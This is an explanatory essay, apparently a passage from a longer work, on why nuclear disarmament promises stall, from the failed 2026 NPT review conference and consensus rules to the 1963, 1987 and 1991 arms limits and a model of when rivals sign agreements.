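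About 23 percent of the disarmament actions were moving forward, though not necessarily finished, compared with 50 percent of those on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and 61 percent of those on nuclear energy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the P5, since many of the other actions only required states to carry on as before.

Gandenberger and her colleagues work for a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, and they had to judge commitments with vague verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate". But *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan* (Mukhatzhanova, 2013), from a separate monitoring project at a research centre, also found very limited progress on disarmament.

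### How the 2026 Review Conference ended

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

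The four-week 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, again without a final document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of a text everyone could accept. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the main objections.

| Who objected | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | A statement that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons; no language supporting the test ban |
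| Iran | No such statement about itself; condemnation of the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites |
| Russia | No mention of Zaporizhzhia or, apparently, of North Korea's weapons programme |
| Japan, South Korea and some European states | To keep the passages that Viet dropped to satisfy Russia |
| Many states without nuclear weapons | A commitment by the P5 to resume arms control negotiations urgently |

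The American attempt to remove support for the test ban failed, but the dispute over Iran remained. Viet could have formally presented the draft and made one government block it in public. He decided not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral.

The P5 had quarrelled throughout the conference, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that passages on a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to producing bomb material were removed or weakened. A reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons was also removed. The last draft contained a call for "constructive dialogue" and a note that it "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

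The final version weakened even the plan to make the P5 answer questions about their records. According to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, earlier drafts would have had them present national reports in an interactive session during every review cycle. The final version required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary", which probably meant without campaigners or international organisations. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, so the members lost that section too.

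Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the P5's resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The dispute over Iran probably explains why there was no final document. The P5's editing explains why few governments fought hard to save the draft, which would not have committed any state to cut its warheads.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force. Elbahtimy finds such reassurance misguided, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to keep investing in it. The next review conference is not until 2031.

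### The P5 process

Between review conferences, the P5 hold their own meetings, known as the P5 process. Britain proposed it and hosted the first conference in London in September 2009. The British hoped greater openness among the five would make later cuts easier and show other NPT members that the P5 took Article VI seriously.

The P5 sometimes send senior officials to their conferences, at about the level of a deputy minister, and sometimes technical experts, but heads of government have never attended. The conferences took place roughly once a year at first, but Hoell (2019) notes a pause in 2017 and 2018. In 2024 the P5 held at least three working meetings, in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai, according to official statements collected by CNS, an American research centre, in *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026).

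The P5's main early project was a glossary of nuclear terms. Berger and Chalmers (2014) explain in *The Art of the Possible* that the five states worried they could not discuss limits properly without agreeing on what words meant. The states considered more than 2,000 terms and chose about 200 to define first. This was a reasonable place to start, since a treaty that limits "strategic missiles" has to define them. But the glossary was not part of the 2010 action plan, and it took up much of the P5's effort while half of the disarmament actions made no progress.

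On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and the Shenzhen declaration later repeated this. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, noted that the five had never before affirmed this together. Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Nunn, who as a senator had bargained with Carter over SALT II, welcomed the statement and called on the leaders to instruct their governments to act on it. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders' declaration.

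France now chairs the process. In April 2026 its foreign minister proposed an ambitious agenda, including the test ban, a halt to producing bomb material, and talks on strategic stability. Officials from the five countries met in New York in the week of 5 October, without publicity. When the Arms Control Association reported on the meeting in its November magazine, none of the five governments had publicly said what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything. Secrecy can help officials speak frankly, but it also prevents other NPT members from judging whether a meeting was useful.

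### What makes a promise easy to break?

Article VI and the 2022 statement have no deadline, put no official in charge, define no measure of success and set no penalty for doing nothing. A government can neglect such promises for decades without clearly breaking them at any particular point. BASIC (2015), a British research organisation, similarly criticised the 2010 plan for setting out no timelines, noting that governments disagreed about how much progress was enough.

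Some of the NPT promises did have dates, so it is possible to check whether the dates helped.

| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban (1995) | 1996 | Done in September 1996 |
| Bring the test ban into force (2000) | None, only "without delay" | Not done |
| Hold a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (2010) | 2012 | Missed |
| P5 to report on their disarmament efforts (2010) | 2014 | Done, but with little new information |
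| Reduce and eventually eliminate all nuclear weapons (2010) | None | The total has fallen, but the number of usable weapons is rising |

Berger and Chalmers found that many states without nuclear weapons thought the P5 had submitted the 2014 reports only because there was a deadline. But the deadline did not make the reports informative. China left out the size of its arsenal, and the headings the P5 had agreed on were too general for readers to compare the five countries. The Middle East conference also had a deadline, as well as an official in charge of organising it, but it did not take place. It needed the cooperation of Israel, which is not an NPT member.

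Measures of success are harder to specify than deadlines. One of the thirteen steps was to give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy, and the United States argued that it had already done so in its 1994 policy review. Negotiators face a dilemma, according to Squassoni, because governments are less likely to fulfil a specific promise exactly as worded but can interpret a vague one however they like.

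The P5 also face few consequences for breaking these promises. Until 1995, other members could threaten not to renew the treaty, but they gave up that leverage when they extended it indefinitely. They can still threaten to leave, but the threat isn't very credible, because a country that left would encourage its neighbours to reconsider their own promises not to build nuclear weapons. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 because the promised Middle East conference hadn't been held, but it stayed in the treaty.

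New START was a more demanding promise. Besides its warhead limit and inspections, it gave the two countries seven years to reach the limits, and both did so by February 2018.

Adding a date and a number to Article VI would not be enough. Governments tend to make precise promises when they already intend to keep them, and the American and Russian governments had both decided they could accept a limit of 1,550 warheads. Gandenberger and colleagues note that in 2010 the P5 refused any concrete or time-bound measures that would have required them to negotiate disarmament. The vague wording made later inaction easier, but it was also a sign that they were unwilling to commit.

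### The security-conditions defence

The P5 say that disarmament depends on security conditions, not that they have abandoned Article VI. In 2009 they spoke of "creating the conditions" for further progress, and at their 2019 conference in Beijing they agreed to work for an international environment "more conducive" to disarmament. They also point to what they have already done, noting in 2016 that the world's stock of nuclear weapons was at its lowest in more than half a century.

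This defence has some merit. Governments built nuclear weapons partly because they feared one another, and they made their largest cuts when the Cold War ended and that fear subsided. A state that disarmed while its rivals did not might make itself and its allies less safe. Article VI also applies to every member and covers general and complete disarmament, so the P5 can fairly say that other states have obligations too.

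But the P5 create many of the conditions they complain about. Russia invaded Ukraine, China is expanding its arsenal, and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The P5's joint statements also don't specify which conditions would be good enough, so a government can always say that conditions are not yet right, and nobody can prove it wrong.

The defence also explains slow disarmament better than it explains the absence of negotiations. Article VI requires negotiations in good faith, and the United States and the Soviet Union held them during the Cold War. In the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), campaigners told the delegates in New York that there were no active disarmament negotiations among the P5. The United States could reply that it had proposed talks among all five, and that China had publicly said it had no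 interest in them.

### One state's veto in Geneva

Some diplomats blame procedure more than they blame the P5. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Even its programme of work needs consensus every year. A state can therefore block negotiations before they start, without voting against a treaty. The Conference has produced no treaty since the test ban in 1996.

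In August 1996, India blocked the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the finished text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, partly because the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty still cannot enter into force until 44 specified states, including India, ratify it.

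The next treaty on the Conference's list would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included negotiating it, but Pakistan then blocked work from starting. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks. In their joint statements, the P5 have repeatedly supported immediate negotiations and regretted the deadlock.

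Pakistan's objection is a strong example of one state holding up a treaty that the most powerful states say they want, but the talks were already stuck before 2009. Squassoni recalls that China and Russia insisted for years on linking them to talks on space weapons. In 2004 the United States proposed a treaty without any verification, a step back from what the members had agreed in 1995. The P5 can easily support negotiations in a body where they know another state will object.

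Consensus is difficult in a large group, even when each member is unlikely to object. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is about 52 percent in a body of 65 (0.99⁶⁵), 28 percent with 128 members, and 15 percent with 191.

Governments consider what other governments will do when they decide whether to object. If Russia is going to object to a proposal, another government that dislikes it can stay quiet and let Russia take the blame. One public objection may therefore hide several private ones, and removing the objector's veto might only bring the others into the open.

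### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The same rule governs talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members add rules on particular weapons by consensus.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Members began informal meetings with experts |
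| 2017 | A formal group of government experts started work |
| 2019 | Members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles |
| 2021 | A review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty |
| 2023 | Members asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding |
| 2026 | Another review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty |

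The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and most of its members want faster progress. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed another by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. In November 2025 a third resolution passed in committee by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against this one. These resolutions aren't binding, so a government can vote for one without giving up any weapons.

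The latest review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year.

The talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The Guardian report stresses Russia's objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.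 Both governments have long argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes this result more accurately than "collapse", which is slightly too strong. The members had been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and they can now work on an agreement itself. But any member can still block it, and the members have not decided whether it will be binding.

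### Would a different rule help?

The consensus rule alone cannot explain why agreement has become so much rarer, because the same rule applied in the 1990s, when states agreed to two important bans. The Conference on Disarmament completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. In 1995, the members of the conventional weapons treaty banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The major powers were willing to accept both bans.

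The consensus rule still does some damage because it lets a government stop talks before anyone has to say what it would accept, and it favors drafts that ask for very little. The 2026 NPT draft lost many of its specific commitments this way and still failed. A majority vote would at least produce a text that governments had to accept or reject openly.

Consensus also helps keep powerful states in these bodies, because nobody can outvote them on their own security. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a majority adopted a ban on autonomous weapons over Russian and American objections, neither country would have to obey it. A country that expected to fight one of them might then refuse to join as well. Supporters of the landmine ban, which governments negotiated outside the consensus system, argue that such treaties can still influence states that stay out.

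Changing the procedure would help most where the major powers want a treaty and a smaller state is blocking it. The ban on producing bomb material may be such a case, if the P5 are sincere in supporting it. They could test this by negotiating a ban among themselves, without Pakistan. On autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States are among the objectors, so a majority vote could produce a treaty sooner but could not make either of them join.

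## When have leaders acted, and what moved them?

American and Soviet leaders accepted important nuclear limits in 1963, 1987 and 1991, although many other attempts failed because of distrust, domestic opposition and fear of inspectors. The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors, the 1987 treaty gave them wide access, and the leaders made the 1991 cuts without a treaty.

### Fallout and the partial test ban

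In the Bravo test at the end of February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. It was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and nearly twice as powerful as expected. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, recount that its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one crew member. From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive metal that was getting into food.

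Fallout was easier to campaign against than the threat of nuclear war because it was already harming people, and a test ban could stop most of the harm quickly. An American government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

President Eisenhower worried about his country's image. In 1954 he told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put him under pressure to do the same. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

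By the spring of 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed to ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a limited time. Their leaders were due to meet in Paris that May and still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States soon followed. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

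The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened both John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, notes that both men mentioned arms control in their messages as the crisis ended. In December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year. He thought he was agreeing to an American proposal, because Soviet officials had understood the negotiator Arthur Dean to suggest two to four. Dean, who had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten.

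By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections, according to a chronology in TIME, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

### Why seven and three were far apart

The two governments were arguing about underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. American officials had originally wanted 20 inspections a year to examine 20 percent of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors. Suppose six of the 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one. Their chance of finding at least one test in *k* inspections would be 1 − C(94, *k*)/C(100, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

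| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a test among 100 tremors | Chance among 35 tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 44% |
| 7 | 36% | 77% |
| 20 | 75% | More than 99% |

Under these assumptions, cutting inspections from seven to three roughly halves the chance of catching a cheat when there are 100 tremors. But the result depends heavily on the number of tremors, and in late 1958 a US Air Force office greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The Soviets rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. If the true number was 35 (an invented figure), seven inspections would have been as effective as 20 would be with 100 tremors.

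In practice, inspectors would have used intelligence to choose the most suspicious sites, so their chances would have been better than these. A compromise at five might have been reasonable. But the two sides had also failed to agree on how an inspection would work, and Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. He described the transparency–security trade-off when he later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

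### The retreat to a smaller treaty

Another solution had been available since April 1959, when Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests. Instruments outside a country could detect those tests, so the ban would need no inspectors. The United States later offered to include tests underwater and in space, and had a draft treaty ready by August 1962. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963.

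Kennedy, Khrushchev and Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged secret messages that spring. In June, Kennedy gave a speech calling for better relations and promised not to resume atmospheric tests if other countries also refrained from them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

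Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and Khrushchev immediately said that he would allow no inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. The negotiators turned to the 1962 draft and settled their two main disagreements within days. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and the Soviets accepted a clause that let a country withdraw. The Soviets also dropped their demand for a non-aggression pact. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiations lasted 12 days.

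Kennedy still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued that April for testing "in all environments". They approved the treaty on condition that underground testing would continue and that the government would improve its monitoring of other countries. Kennedy invited senators to the signing in Moscow and lobbied doubtful Republicans. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

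The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, but testing moved underground and became routine. Kennedy had also hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, but it did poorly at that. He even told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev might act with the United States against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France, which also refused to sign, carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

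### The freeze movement and the missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a dispute over missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach western European cities. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying American missiles from 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviets scrapped their missiles. Many people thought his advisers supported it because they were sure Moscow would refuse.

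Protest against nuclear weapons was growing on both sides of the Atlantic. The American campaign called for a freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had drafted the proposal in 1980, and its simplicity helped it spread. Around a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983.

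Reagan opposed the freeze because he thought it would preserve a Soviet advantage, and the Senate rejected it. Huge protests in western Europe did not stop the new American missiles from arriving in November 1983. The Soviets then walked out of the talks, and a year later Reagan won re-election in 49 of the 50 states. The movement failed to win a freeze, but it may have influenced how Reagan and his advisers talked about nuclear weapons and what they were willing to negotiate.

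### The war scare of 1983

In early November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published a secret 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisory board. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviets "on a hair trigger".

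The exercise was unusually realistic. American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads, and a larger set of manoeuvres that autumn included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers. The Soviets and their allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded their other aircraft for several days and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, decided not to raise the alert level in response. The board thought he had acted correctly but out of instinct, because nobody had told him what the Soviet activity might mean.

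Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), disputes that there was a near-miss. Using archives from the former Soviet bloc, he found that RYaN, the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack, was far from ready in 1983. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union that year, had said in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles accepts that western documents support the story of a near-miss, but he thinks their writers were mistaken.

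The board had access to American intelligence files but could only infer what Soviet leaders thought. The records Miles used are better evidence of their thinking, though a Soviet bloc archive might not contain fears that leaders did not share with their allies. Some Soviet forces probably took precautions, but it seems less likely that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering an attack.

Reagan's reaction matters more for explaining the treaty, and he did become worried. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. In June 1984 he read a CIA memorandum on the Soviet preparations and called them "really scary". Two other experiences in autumn 1983 affected him. He watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, and said it left him "greatly depressed". He also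 received his first briefing on American nuclear war plans, according to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*.

Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before any of this happened. He had called for their eventual elimination in March 1983, in the speech where he described the Soviet Union as an evil empire. The scare probably changed his view of the Soviets more than his view of the weapons. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials genuinely feared the United States.

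### Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it. That September Gorbachev asked for a quick meeting to get negotiations moving, and the two met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October.

According to Blanton and Savranskaya's *Reykjavik*, Gorbachev told his aides before the summit he feared that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into a new arms race and would lose it, because the country was already doing as much as it could. He called the American Pershing II missiles in Europe a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. But he also said the main theme was the "liquidation" of nuclear weapons, a goal that went well beyond what the economy required.

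American officials expected little from the meeting. One White House adviser wrote that Reagan would have to coax Gorbachev into revealing his position. Instead, Gorbachev offered to cut long-range weapons by half, including the heavy missiles in which the Soviets had a large lead. He also stopped insisting that any deal on missiles in Europe count British and French weapons.

In their last session, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons by 1996. Reagan suggested that they return to Iceland that year to destroy the last missiles together. The obstacle was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, partly in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years, but Reagan refused.

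Reagan saw missile defence as insurance against a madman or a cheat, and he promised to share it. Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States attack first and block Soviet retaliation. He did not believe the promise, since the Americans would not even share "milking machines". During the overnight talks between the two sides' experts, Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, had also said that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust". But Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat the system cheaply, so he could arguably have accepted Reagan's terms at little risk.

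Even if Gorbachev had agreed, abolition would probably have failed. Blanton and Savranskaya write that Reagan was the only person in Washington who was serious about giving up nuclear deterrence. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was appalled. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) shows that the Joint Chiefs warned that eliminating just ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. Two leaders shared a goal, but too few decision makers supported it to meet Post and colleagues' definition of political will.

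Gorbachev softened his position on missile defence two weeks later, but the Americans would not discuss it. Reagan was also about to lose authority because of the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

### The missiles that both sides destroyed

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a deal on missiles in Europe. The zero option was still available, and by then both governments were willing to extend it to shorter-range missiles and to missiles in Asia. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

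By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and monitored a factory in each country. Gorbachev had given up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan, but he had got the United States to remove its Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

The treaty did not cover long-range missiles or any missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Each country could also keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed. Destroying 2,692 missiles was therefore a small step when the world had about 70,000 warheads, but the treaty showed that the superpowers could accept inspections, and it set a pattern for later treaties. It lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019 over Russia's violation.

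### The 1991 cuts without a treaty

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control its thousands of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. These included artillery shells, land mines and missiles, and many were small and scattered among the republics.

On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove tactical weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He invited Gorbachev to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin repeated these promises for Russia and slightly extended them. The announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

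Bush could move quickly partly because the military had already studied the idea. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked for a review of tactical weapons. According to the research organisation NTI, the review recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, unreliable and largely made obsolete by accurate conventional weapons. Paul Wolfowitz and other Pentagon civilians had strongly opposed the recommendation. Gorbachev had also been proposing cuts to tactical weapons for years, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

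Small teams prepared both announcements, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018). The Americans kept even the State Department out until the last moment. Bush needed no Senate vote because he was not signing a treaty. He left out the weapons that mattered most for deterrence, including submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Los Angeles Times noted at the time, in *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, that one American Trident submarine could still destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour.

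The initiatives removed far more weapons than the INF Treaty did. Sokov and Potter put the total at 25,000 or more, most of which have since been dismantled. But the two governments did not exchange numbers at the start or allow inspections, so outsiders must rely on estimates. Russia says it has cut the Soviet stock of tactical weapons by 75 percent. If an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 weapons in 1991 is right, about 5,500 remained after that cut, but no one outside the Russian government can confirm either figure.

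The two countries also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would put some naval weapons into "central storage". The United States understood this to mean sites far from the ships that could carry the weapons, while Russia understood it to mean any site run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases.

In October 2004 Russia said that the initiatives were a goodwill gesture and no longer bound it. It probably completed the promised cuts anyway, two or three years later. In 2018 it said the initiatives were still "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter judge them a success because the cuts went deeper than those in any treaty and continued when relations worsened. They are probably right about the 1990s, when Russia had little money and wanted to consolidate its weapons. Their judgement is less reassuring about the future,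 because Russia could rebuild its tactical forces without breaking any binding limit.

Gorbachev wanted a binding treaty with verification, not just parallel promises, and he proposed negotiations in his reply to Bush. The United States was not ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. American officials still complain that no treaty limits Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. The United States might have had one if Bush had accepted Gorbachev's proposal, although there was very little time to negotiate it.

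### Which explanation fits?

In each case, somebody had proposed the main idea at least four years before leaders adopted it.

| | 1963 test ban | 1987 INF Treaty | 1991 initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea already available | Atmospheric ban, proposed in 1959 | Zero option, proposed in 1981 | Cuts Gorbachev had proposed years earlier |
| What changed | Cuban crisis and better relations | A new Soviet leader, who dropped the link to SDI | Failed coup in Moscow |
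| Who pressed for it | Anti-testing campaigners, Macmillan, non-aligned states | Peace movements, European allies, the two leaders | Bush, his advisers and the Joint Chiefs |
| How others could check | Instruments outside the country | Inspectors, exchanges of data and satellites | No agreed method |
| What it left out | Underground tests, France and China | Long-range, air-launched and sea-launched missiles; warheads | Most long-range weapons; any binding limit |

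Lawrence Wittner gives most of the credit to public pressure in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history completed in 2003. He argues that governments wanted to keep and improve their nuclear weapons and restrained themselves mainly because a worldwide movement made the weapons a political liability. The 1963 ban fits his account well. Kennedy worried about radiation in milk when none of his advisers did, and he wanted to finish the 1962 tests quickly because of world opinion. But the movement wanted to end all testing, and leaders stopped only the tests that alarmed the public while keeping the ones the military valued most.

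Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest influenced American decisions to enter arms talks. Protesters could threaten a president's electoral support, strengthen sympathetic members of Congress, or supply ideas that officials used in internal debates. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the claim that protest produces treaties, because an American movement cannot make Moscow agree. It also fits the freeze, which never became policy but pressed Reagan to show that he was negotiating. The United States had no comparable movement in 1991, although opposition to nuclear weapons in Germany and South Korea was one of Bush's reasons for acting.

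Supporters of Reagan's military policy give a nearly opposite explanation of the INF Treaty. They think the Pershing IIs brought the Soviets to accept zero intermediate-range missiles, and Gorbachev's remark about a gun to the temple supports this view. But the deployment first caused the Soviets to walk out of the talks, and serious progress came only after Gorbachev took power. The missiles gave the Soviets a reason to want a deal, and Gorbachev was willing to concede much more for one than his predecessors had been.

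Economic strain is a similarly limited explanation. Gorbachev clearly worried about the cost of the arms race, and even Yegor Ligachev, who later became his conservative critic, said that neither country could bear the burden any longer. But the Soviet economy was already struggling under Leonid Brezhnev and Andropov, who reached no such agreement. In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb even though the war had ruined the country. Economic strain makes arms limits more attractive, but a leader can cut other spending instead.

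Individual leaders therefore seem to have been indispensable to the INF Treaty. A more conventional president might have treated Gorbachev's abolition plan as propaganda, and a more cautious Soviet leader would not have destroyed twice as many missiles as the United States. But a leader's character alone cannot explain the timing. Khrushchev refused an atmospheric test ban in 1959 and accepted one in 1963. Reagan was president both in 1983, when the talks on missiles in Europe collapsed, and in 1987, when he signed the treaty.

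### When politics at home becomes unpredictable

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) uses data on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 to argue that agreements become more likely when a country's domestic politics becomes volatile, for instance because of a new leader or social unrest. Volatility makes a rival less sure that its old judgement of that country still holds. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty can create an opening for agreement, although people usually regard it as an obstacle.

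She argues that governments reach arms control agreements by two paths. Governments that trust each other may hold back without a formal agreement. If one becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as exchanges of reports. Governments that expect to be cheated normally sign nothing. If one changes enough to raise some doubt about that expectation, the other may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

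An example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Norland gains 10 if its rival Sudmark complies. If Sudmark cheats, Norland loses 8 under an informal understanding, 5 if the two countries exchange reports, and 1 if it has inspectors in Sudmark. Exchanging reports lowers Norland's payoff by 0.6, and inspections lower it by 2.2 because Sudmark's inspectors would visit Norland too. With no deal, Norland gets 0.

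| Norland's estimate that Sudmark will comply | Informal understanding | Exchange of reports | Inspections | Norland's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | 7.9 | 6.7 | Informal understanding |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Exchange of reports |
| 40% | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Inspections |
| 10% | −6.2 | −4.1 | −2.1 | No deal |

Hedging is the move from 90 to 70 percent, and risking is the move from 10 to 40 percent. In the second case, Norland still thinks Sudmark will probably cheat. It signs because compliance has become likely enough to be worth testing, and inspectors limit the damage if Sudmark does cheat.

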